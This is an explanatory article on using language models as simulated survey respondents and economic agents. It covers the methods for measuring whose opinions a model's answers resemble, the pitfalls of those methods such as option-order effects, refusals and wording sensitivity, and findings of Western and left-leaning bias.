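# Which people language models represent: Western and left-leaning bias in simulated surveys and economic experiments

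## Language models as survey respondents and economic agents

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so it can fill in a questionnaire. Since the early 2020s, researchers, and later polling companies and consumer brands, have used such models to simulate people. They ask a model the questions they would otherwise ask members of the public, and treat its answers as an estimate of what the public would say. A *silicon sample* is a set of such answers, generated by a model that plays many respondents in turn, each from a description. *AI polls are fake polls*, an essay on Nate Silver's website, lists "synthetic sampling" and "creating synthetic audiences" as other names for the practice.

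By default, language models tend to answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people worldwide, and more like left-leaning Americans than like the American public as a whole. How this bias affects the results of a simulated poll or economic experiment depends first on how a model arrives at an answer.

### How a model comes to have an answer

Developers begin by training a model to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, word fragment) that might come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. Suppose a sentence continues with "unfair" in 70 of 100 texts and with "fair" in the other 30. A model that gives "unfair" the probability *p* then has an average penalty of −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities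 towards the frequencies in its training text. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

A model therefore need not give one middling answer to everything. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) compares a model to a random number generator. If millions of people had each written down a random number between 0 and 1, a model trained on their reports would return any number in that range about equally often, rather than always answering 0.5. In principle, one model can hold a whole spread of opinion. The comparison fits a base model better than the assistants most people use, because developers train those assistants further.

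A base model makes a poor assistant because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good replies, have people compare replies, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind those raters preferred. This *post-training* turns the model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Horton and colleagues value it because it makes a model follow instructions, including the instruction to play a role. But it can also shift the model's answers to opinion questions. If raters prefer one sort of reply about rent control, that reply becomes more probable, regardless of how common it was in the text the model was first trained on.

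A language model has an answer to a question about rent control even if nobody meant it to have one. It assigns each option a probability, which depends on the text and ratings used to train it and on any standing instructions from the developer. Researchers can read these probabilities directly if the developer exposes them, or ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. An assistant may decline to take a side, which is one reason survey prompts usually insist on one of the listed options. A model's *default answers* are the ones it gives when nobody has told it whom to imitate. These differ between models. In a game about dividing money, Horton and colleagues found that some models by default chose the split with the largest total, while others chose the split that favoured the chooser.

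### One question, with and without a persona

A survey prompt can be very short. The following one adapts a question that Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked in a study of fairness in 1986, and it asks for a default answer:

> A hardware shop sells snow shovels for $15. After a heavy snowfall, it raises the price to $20. Is this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair? Reply with one of these four answers and nothing else.

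The second version adds a *persona*, a description of the person whom the model is to play:

> Answer as a 61-year-old man who lives in a small town in Ohio, left school at 18, runs a repair business and calls himself a conservative. A hardware shop sells snow shovels for $15. After a heavy snowfall, it raises the price to $20. Is this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair? Reply with one of these four answers and nothing else.

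Verasight, an American survey company, has run tests with a prompt that tells the model to stand in for a human respondent and then gives it a persona, a question and the permitted answers. Using a persona to change a model's answers is called *conditioning*. To build a silicon sample, a researcher runs a prompt like this perhaps a thousand times, each with a different persona. The personas may copy real people who took an earlier survey, or the researcher may draw traits such as age, sex and education at random in the proportions that a census reports. The political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues, whose work on American election surveys made the method popular, called the property it relies on "algorithmic fidelity".

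Economists give the simulated person a budget, some information and a set of preferences as well as an identity. Horton calls a language model in this role *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Even a persona as short as "You are a socialist" affects the model's answers. In the shovel experiment of Horton and colleagues, socialist personas condemned price rises that libertarian ones tolerated.

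Whether any of these answers is right depends on the *target population*, the real group whose answers or behaviour a researcher wants to reproduce. About 82 percent of Kahneman's respondents judged the price rise unfair or very unfair. Those respondents lived in Toronto and Vancouver. Nobody recorded their politics, but Horton and colleagues think it plausible that such an urban sample leaned left. A model with a left-leaning default could match their answers closely and still be a bad guide to how people in small-town Ohio would answer.

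*Representativeness* is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches the distribution of answers in the target population. If 55 percent of a country favours a tax and 45 percent opposes it, a model that favours the tax every time matches the majority view but leaves out the 45 percent who oppose it.

### Who uses simulated respondents

Pollsters are interested in language models because of the low response rates and expense of surveys. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it is not neutral.) According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while using a model takes a few minutes and costs little.

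The most modest use is testing a questionnaire before real people see it. Gallup is studying this with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) reports that about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Each agent is based on one member's interview and ordinary survey answers. Such an agent is a *digital twin*, a persona that a researcher builds from a detailed record of one real person to predict that person's answers. Gallup hopes its agents can help refine questions and test new concepts, and perhaps model hard-to-reach groups, but it rules out using them for its published population estimates. The agents' early results on general population estimates were close enough to human answers to justify continuing, particularly for questions close to the interview topics.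 Gallup still wants to measure, among other things, how quickly accuracy falls as questions move further from those topics.

Other polling companies have set different limits on simulated respondents. YouGov sells a product called Parallax, which simulates answers with digital twins of its own panel members and lets the client check them against a live survey in as little as half an hour. The company offers it for one-off studies and says that it cannot replace tracking studies, which follow opinion over time. Ipsos is building and testing panels of digital twins with a Stanford laboratory. The Pew Research Center interviews only real people and has said so publicly, but it has also tested digital twins. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) report that synthetic surveys built on digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, and that errors were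 especially common for Republicans and for Black adults.

The larger sums are in market research. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, puts Simile's value at $2 billion after its July 2026 funding round and names Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront among its clients. The pharmacy chain CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's own figures put its accuracy at 85 to 99 percent. A study by Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs made a firmer comparison, testing simulated shoppers against 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated ideas for personal-care products. The simulated shoppers reached about 90 percent of the reliability of the human surveys. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* that the surveys asked hypothetical questions and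 nobody checked what the respondents went on to buy.

Political campaigns have also started to use simulated respondents. The New Statesman (2026) describes a company, Prime Radiant, that is preparing them for a British mayoral election, so that canvassers can get suggestions about what to raise with voters on each street. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab explained to Karpas (2026) his rules for when a party may rely on a simulated focus group. He says a party should not use one to understand how voters make sense of politics, but may use one to test a message if the decision is small and reversible and the simulation is close enough to real voters. Choosing whether to enter an alliance would not qualify. The cheapest method is to ask a chatbot to invent a persona, and Novelli worries that models imitate average behaviour well but outliers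 badly, when outliers in politics often influence everyone else.

Unlabelled simulated answers can also be mistaken for public opinion. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts that the news site Axios cited "polling data" from Aaru, a start-up, and had to add a note telling readers that Aaru is a simulation company.

Academic economists mostly ask for less. Horton and colleagues recommend simulated experiments chiefly as pilots. A researcher can find out in minutes, for a trivial sum, whether a result hangs on the wording of a question or how large a human sample the real experiment will need. They hold that findings about people still require data from people, and they place the method nearer to economic theory than to fieldwork. (All three have a financial stake in a company that makes software for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.)

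Macroeconomic models with many agents follow an artificial economy household by household and firm by firm. Horton and colleagues quote the economist Robert Lucas, who wrote in 1980 that artificial economies could serve as laboratories for policies too expensive to try out in real ones. Traditionally, the modeller writes a fixed rule for each household's behaviour. In newer versions, a language model replaces the rule. The prompt states a household's income, savings and current prices, the language model replies with how much the household will work and spend, and the program adds up the replies and computes the next month's prices. Any tilt in the simulated households' answers therefore enters the totals and feeds back to the households through those prices.

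These uses therefore differ in how closely the simulated people must match the real population. A researcher can catch a confusing question even if the respondents are all somewhat alike, but needs the right people in the right proportions to estimate what share of voters supports a tax or how much households will cut their spending.

### Why a model's answers are not a sample

A pollster estimates those proportions by drawing a sample. Ideally, every adult in the country has a known chance of selection, which lets the pollster calculate an estimate and its margin of error. A poll falls well short of this ideal when 98 in 100 people don't respond, but the pollster still knows who did respond and can give more weight to underrepresented groups.

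The people who wrote a model's training text are not a probability sample. Horton and colleagues trace several rounds of selection, none of which aimed at a cross-section of the population: people choose what to write and post, peer review decides which studies reach the journals, and developers keep or discard sources by criteria that they often do not publish. Developers also hire raters for post-training to judge replies, not to represent a public. Because the chances of selection are unknown, there is no basis for computing weights. Collecting more replies gives a more precise estimate of what the model answers but does not bring those answers closer to the public's. YouGov, which sells simulated answers, concedes that they cannot carry a margin of error without real respondents.

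Psychology has long had a milder form of this problem. Most of its samples come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and their results do not always hold elsewhere. Horton and colleagues accept that people who write in public are a highly selected group, but reply that this matters little for the questions economists tend to ask. For example, people everywhere buy less of something when its price rises. This defence is fair for researchers who need only the direction of an effect, but weaker for those who need its size or the number of people who think a price rise is unfair.

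One could also reply that a simulation does not have to be a sample if it predicts well. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples, though he grants that forecasters may use any model that works, without talking to any voters. But he argues that polls fall awkwardly between forecasts and measurements. An election forecast can eventually be checked against the vote count, but it is much less clear what counts as a correct estimate of the share of people who would vote for a candidate today. There is no such count for most survey questions, so the only check is to ask real people.

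When that check shows a gap, the remedy depends on its cause. Chen and colleagues note that survey methodologists distinguish errors of representation from errors of measurement, and simulations need a similar distinction. *Composition error* occurs when the simulated population has the wrong mix of groups, such as too many graduates and too few people from small towns. *Response error* occurs when the model answers wrongly for a group even though the prompt tells it to play that group, so a perfect mix of personas would still produce a wrong total.

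## Measuring whose answers a model gives

Researchers need to know how far a model's answers are from the public's before they can tell composition error from response error. They usually give the model a survey that people have already answered, then compute the distance between the model's distribution of answers and that of each group of respondents. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. A typical poll had thousands of respondents, so the team could work out how the whole public and 60 demographic groups answered.

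The researcher gives the model the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". This measures the model's default answers or, if the prompt also assigns a persona, how well the model imitates a group. The result depends on how the researcher obtains a distribution of answers from the model and how they score it. In a review of this literature, *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers have sometimes overlooked how much these choices matter.

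### Three ways to get a distribution

Santurkar and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each option's letter being the next token (word fragment), ignored all other possible tokens, and scaled the results to add up to 100 percent. In their example, a model playing a Democrat is asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. It gives a probability of about 55 percent to "a great deal", 45 percent to "a fair amount" and almost nothing to the two remaining options.

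Repeated sampling works even if the developer hides the token probabilities. If each reply is a single letter, the counts of each letter estimate the same distribution as the probabilities, with some noise. The software must draw each token at random according to its probability. Many studies instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so returns one answer rather than a distribution. A variant of sampling needs only one request, which asks the model to write out 30 answers as a string of letters (ABBBAABD...).

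A researcher can also simply ask the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each option.

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods on questions from OpinionQA, international surveys and a new survey about which books people would like to read. They told the models which group to imitate, and in some runs also gave them that group's real answers to five similar questions. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the group's.

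| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

A guesser who gives every option an equal share has an error of 0.363 on this test. So the same model looks worse than ignorant by its token probabilities and fairly well informed by its stated percentages. (Some of the error in the middle column is unavoidable, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.)

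Token probabilities do badly largely because they are concentrated on one or two options. When Meister and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's probabilities to spread them more evenly, its error fell to 0.273, but the same adjustment barely helped Llama 3. They also told models to simulate a coin that lands heads with a given probability. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated probability, while the other two methods came much closer.

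Even the best results are modest. On the two American datasets, GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how other people had answered. Meister and colleagues remark that nobody would want to base a social survey on such guesses.

Stated percentages also may not match what the model answers when it plays a member of the group. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) treat the percentages as a model's knowledge of a group and the token probabilities as its behaviour. They asked three open models to play typical respondents from the countries of the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. On average, the two methods gave different most likely answers for 37 percent of the questions. Their earlier paper, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), used stated percentages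 because they fit human answers better. *Speak vs. Know* instead proposes a weighted average of the two distributions. Over six models and three datasets, this average raised agreement with the model's own most likely answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent, but also raised the error against human answers from 28.8 to 33.8 percent.

The right method therefore depends on the purpose. Someone estimating public opinion can use the percentages. But a simulation of a thousand households, each giving its own answer, depends on what those households will answer, and even a good set of percentages may not predict that.

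Token probabilities can also misrepresent the model's own written reply. An assistant may start with "Sure" or "As an AI" rather than a letter, so the letter probabilities in that first position may have little to do with the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 OpinionQA questions to six assistants and compared the most probable first letter with the option chosen in the full reply. The two differed in 66 percent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13 percent for the largest. Including a sample answer in the prompt distorted the probabilities further. When the prompt illustrated the format with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter was C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under a plain instruction to start with a letter. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) mentions that supplying a fixed opening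 such as "My answer is" and reading the probabilities after it may help. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the text itself.

### The distance score

Total variation takes no account of the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that always answers "not at all" is badly wrong, yet their total variation distance is the same. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance. They number the options from 1 to *N* and ask how much probability would have to move, and over how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is *N* − 1, when everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other. For each question the score is

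> 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (*N* − 1)

and a model's representativeness is the average over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Refusals have no place on the scale, so the team leaves them out and compares them separately.

In an invented example, a question on whether cities should limit rents has the options "strongly oppose", "oppose", "support" and "strongly support". The public's answers are (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), and a confident model's are (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9). The easiest way to compute the distance is to add up each distribution from the left and compare the running totals. The public's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and the model's are 0, 0 and 0.1. The gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 add up to a distance of 1, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

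A guesser who knows nothing about rents or the public might give each option 0.25. The running totals are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the gaps add up to 0.4, and the score is 0.87. This uniform guesser looks much more representative than the confident model, even though the confident model had the majority on the right side.

A model that guesses uniformly at random can never score below 0.5, whatever the public thinks, because its answers are on average at most half the scale away from anyone's. Scores of 0.7 or 0.8 can therefore sound better than they are. The score also doesn't show which way a model leans. If the public is evenly divided among the four options, a model that always strongly opposes rent limits and one that always strongly supports them both score 0.5. To find out which way a model leans, one has to compare its scores for different groups or look at the answers themselves.

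The uniform guesser also causes a problem when comparing groups, because it scores higher for a group whose answers are more evenly spread. Suppose one group is divided on rents, with answers of (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), and another is more united, with (0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.6). The uniform guesser scores 0.97 for the divided group and 0.70 for the united one. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that its training text came mostly from the divided group.

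### Option order and near-uniform answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that this has happened in real studies. They tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In the paper's illustration, a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.82 when A means "yes" and 0.80 when A means "no". Because the model chooses A almost regardless of what it means, its "yes" share after scaling is 88 percent in one order and 16 percent in the other.

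All the models had a substantial tendency to choose the option labelled A, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The tendency persisted when that option was no longer at the top of the list, so it differs from the human habit of favouring the first option on a written form.

The standard remedy is to ask the question with the options in every possible order and average the results. In the example, this gives 52 percent "yes", nearly an even split, although most real respondents answer "no". Across the survey, once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders, the base models gave nearly uniform answers to every question, whatever their size. The assistants' answers varied more from question to question but were still nearer to the uniform guesser than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to real people, but its answers were nearer to the census than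 to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions are an odd test of whom a model represents, because a model without a persona has no sex or children. But the team found the same pattern in the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and in two international surveys, where models seemed to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and that every model represented widowed people and people over 65 poorly. Within each demographic category, the groups closest to the base models are those whose answers are nearest to uniform, and the poorly represented groups are those whose answers are furthest from it. The spread of answers can therefore explain the result without a theory about who wrote the training text.

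Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the reported shift of post-trained models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could be an artefact too. This is less certain, because Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with shuffled options and different prompts, and reported that their results held. Researchers could separate the explanations by looking at questions on which the public is already left of the middle of the scale. Uniform guessing would put a model to the right of the public there, whereas a real left-wing lean would put it further left.

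Later models still show order effects, though their answers are not always as uniform. Liu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and measured how evenly answers were spread, on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (uniform). Real groups averaged 0.75. When the models were playing a group, their token probabilities averaged 0.32, so they put far too much probability on one answer. Their stated percentages averaged 0.85, which is flatter than real opinion and closer to the uniform guesser. This flatness may be one reason why stated percentages score so well, but it cannot be the only one, since they clearly beat the uniform guesser in the test by Meister and colleagues. It also produces strange rankings. Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions in similarity to OLMo 3.1's default percentages, because Mongolian answers to the survey are nearly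 uniform. This is a reason to doubt any map of the countries that models resemble.

Evidence on order effects from 2026 comes mostly from small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of a small Phi-3 model by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither personas nor fine-tuning (further training on a group's own text) caused the shift. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects on OpinionQA questions in versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama with 7 to 12 billion parameters. But size and further training do not remove every such bias. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), current assistants and reasoning models still have extreme tendencies towards "yes" or "no", depending on the model.

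Researchers disagree about which option models favour, but *GYROval* (2026) describes the size of the order effect as well established. Telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove the effect, nor does having it reason before answering. For models that return only text, *GYROval* concludes that changing the order of the options is the only workable remedy.

### Refusals and forced choices

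Shuffling the options does not address a model's refusal to choose one. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 or 2 percent in assistants, but they measured the probability of the letter next to the option "Refused". This misses refusals that don't start with that letter, such as a reply that the assistant has no personal opinions. Wang and colleagues read the full replies of other models and counted refusals on up to 51 percent of questions.

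Survey researchers would call a model's refusal to answer a question "non-response". As in a poll, if a model answers the bland questions and declines the contested ones, a score based on its answers describes only the bland ones. Most studies avoid this gap by requiring the model to answer, which creates a different problem.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of insisting that a model choose an answer. The study used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant one gave none for about a quarter of the statements.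 In 95 of 100 invalid replies that the team read, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it set out arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals.

Models responded differently to pressure to choose an answer. The team's strongest prompt told the model that it had to choose "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". One version of GPT-3.5 complied more often as the threats grew, the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompts included threats, and GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts. A comparison that drops invalid answers may therefore use a different set of questions for each model.

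The answers also changed when the models wrote free text instead of choosing from a list of options. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to write a blog post or opinion piece on each statement and to take a clear stance. On about one statement in three (19 of 62 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the written one. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement. This suggests that the format itself pushes the models towards agreeing or disagreeing, independently of their politics.

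The two models did have some stable tendencies. On some statements, they gave the same answer however the team asked. The multiple-choice test also gave a repeatable direction for their political lean, though its measure of the size was very unreliable. When the team reworded the opening question in ten ways, the models' positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

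### Small changes in wording

People are sensitive to wording too, and if models were sensitive in the same way, pollsters could use them to detect leading questions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they are, using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew surveys. Some pairs differed by a change known to affect people's answers, such as replacing a neutral choice with "Wouldn't you agree that...?" or removing the middle option. Others differed by a change that people ignore, such as a few typing errors. The team drew 50 answers to every question from each of nine models in the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families.

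No model reacted as people do to all five kinds of wording change, and every model's answers shifted significantly with some of the misspellings. Post-training with human feedback made the Llama 2 models respond less to the changes that affect people and more to the misspellings. Where both the base model and the assistant reacted significantly to a misspelling, the assistant's shift was on average 81 percent larger.

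A good representativeness score did not guarantee that a model would respond to rewording as people do. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost the same score but responded to rewording very differently. This weakens the case for using simulated respondents even to test a questionnaire in advance, which is their most modest use. A model may still help identify confusing questions, but the way its answers change after rewording is poor evidence of how a real sample's answers would change.

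Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether models share the human habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes. Turning questions into a yes/no form changed the models' answers significantly across tasks and in English, German and Polish. In English, however, the models tended towards "no", the opposite of the human habit. The tasks were classifications of legal texts, so the result may not carry over fully to opinion polls. A fixed tendency like this can often be removed, for example by measuring how often the model answers "yes" to a prompt with no content and dividing that tendency out.

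### How much the method alone can change the result

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) measured the combined effect of such choices by giving four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech. The measure was the squared difference between a model's average answer and a country's, with every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069.

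Libovický asked a Mistral model the same questions with two decoding methods, prompting it to reason before answering each time. When the replies were sampled, they differed from US answers by 0.022, about as much as one Western country differs from another. With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, well over twice the gap between Germany and Iran. A stable estimate of the average required about 100 samples, and the full distribution required several hundred, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten.

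A model can also match a population's answers to each question without matching how those answers go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions, first across human respondents and then across repeated runs of a model, each of which answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation. The distance between the two tables of correlations measures how much these patterns differ. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart from each other. The models were between 1.1 and 2.1 away from the human populations, mostly because each model's answers were too consistent with each other.

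The Mistral set-up with the excellent averages had a distance of 1.62. Its simulated Americans held roughly the right opinions on average, but in the wrong combinations. This might not matter to an analyst who only wanted the share of people in favour of a policy, but it would mislead one who asked which people favoured it or what else they believed.

### What a sound measurement includes

A researcher should first control for the order of the answer options, since that is easy to do. For a scale that runs from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", reversing it in half of the runs is enough, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* does. Options without a natural order need a full shuffle. The researcher also needs to test several paraphrases of each question, and should report the range of results across them as well as the average. If that range is wider than the gap between the groups under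 study, the researcher cannot tell which group the model resembles.

Researchers should choose a method of getting the answer distribution that matches the planned use, and check the result with at least one other method. *QSTN* (2025) describes software that handles token probabilities, restricted answers, stated percentages and open replies, so the comparison takes little extra work. Sampling requires at least 100 replies per question, with greedy decoding switched off. Researchers should report refusals and evasive answers separately, by topic, along with the exact prompt that pressed the model for an answer.

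Any distance score needs two comparisons. The first is the score that uniform random guessing would get on the same questions, both for the whole population and for each group. If guessing produces the same ranking of groups as the model, the ranking gives no evidence about whom the model represents. The second is the distance between real groups, which makes the score easier to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, found that most models' answers matched the American public's about as closely as Democrats' answers on climate change match Republicans'. If researchers will use the simulation to study how opinions or decisions go together, they also need to check the correlations between answers.

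Finally, the test should resemble the model's intended use. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make local claims about a model in a particular setting rather than global claims about its values. If an economist wants to simulate how much households save, a model's score on questions about gun laws is weak evidence of how well it will simulate those decisions. A better test would ask the model to make the saving decision, using the simulation's prompt, and compare its replies with what real households did.

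## Which countries' values the answers resemble

Good evidence supports a broad Western lean in models' default answers, but finer claims, such as that a model's answers are more Dutch than Australian, are poorly supported. A 2026 study also argues that the questionnaire itself may produce much of the pattern.

### The first comparisons

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to researchers calling a model's answers "human-like" without saying which humans they meant. They asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Answers from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar.

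The team also correlated the model's average answers with each country's. The further a country was from the United States on an existing measure of cultural distance, the weaker this correlation was (r = −0.70 across 49 countries). The correlation was stronger for richer countries (r = 0.85 with income per person). But the model was an outlier among all the countries on two of the 20 main dimensions along which answers varied. So although the model's answers are closest to Americans', they can still match them poorly.

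In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the company's assistants on 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. Its answers were most like those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1 percent, but 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Simulating voters with this model would therefore have greatly underestimated support for that answer, even among Americans.

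The Anthropic team then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers generally moved towards those of people in that country, but some were caricatures. For example, about 31 percent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer less than 1 percent of the time by default and 74 percent of the time when asked how a Russian would respond. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

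### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Political scientists often summarise the differences between countries with a map devised by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It uses ten survey questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, the qualities children should learn, and national priorities (such as keeping order or fighting rising prices). Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the two weighted combinations of these answers that capture the most variation between people.

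The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, protecting the environment, and tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. People in secular societies put less weight on religion, authority and the traditional family, and are more accepting of divorce and abortion. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores.

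Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on this map among 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" or used similar wording. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and towards the self-expression end, though they differed more on the secular axis. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

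When the prompt instead described someone born and living in a named country, GPT-4o's average distance from the real countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the match improved for 71 percent of them. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Naming the country is therefore not a safe default, and someone simulating Finns should compare results with and without it.

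### Advice to users in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice models give, because people rarely ask an assistant how justifiable divorce is on a scale of 1 to 10 and are more likely to ask what to do about their own marriage. It used ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a woman wants to keep her career after her wedding, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up. Others concern an arranged marriage, ageing parents and a manager's mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers to users from ten countries.

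Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted an "anchor", the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's survey answers.

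The mean gap was +0.76. It was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and +0.68 for Germany, but −0.43 for Japan. Claude and GPT-5.4 both averaged about +0.9, and Gemini averaged half that. By topic, the gap was +1.85 for the woman's career and +1.78 for the arranged marriage, but −0.26 for the employee who thinks a manager is wrong. The models advised that employee to be more deferential than the survey answers would suggest.

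Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to an outdated stereotype, saying the models treat Japanese users as more group-minded than they now are. The result may instead come from the anchors, which average 2.05 for Nigeria and 4.11 for Japan over the ten dilemmas. Adding each country's gap to its anchor gives advice scores of about 3.9 for Nigeria and 3.7 for Japan, so the two countries received almost equally individualist advice, and nearly all the difference between their gaps comes from the anchors. For four of the dilemmas, Japan's anchor is 5.00, the top of the scale, so its gap cannot be positive. Nigeria's anchor for the same four is 1.00 or 1.09, so its gap can hardly be negative. The Japanese reversal remains (−0.48) without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but that calculation still includes two of the anchors at 5.00.

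The anchors themselves may also be unreliable. According to the audit, an anchor of 5.00 puts the country's average at the very end of the survey's answer scale, which could only happen if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The anchor for attitudes to divorce comes from question 45 of the survey, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists divorce as question 185.

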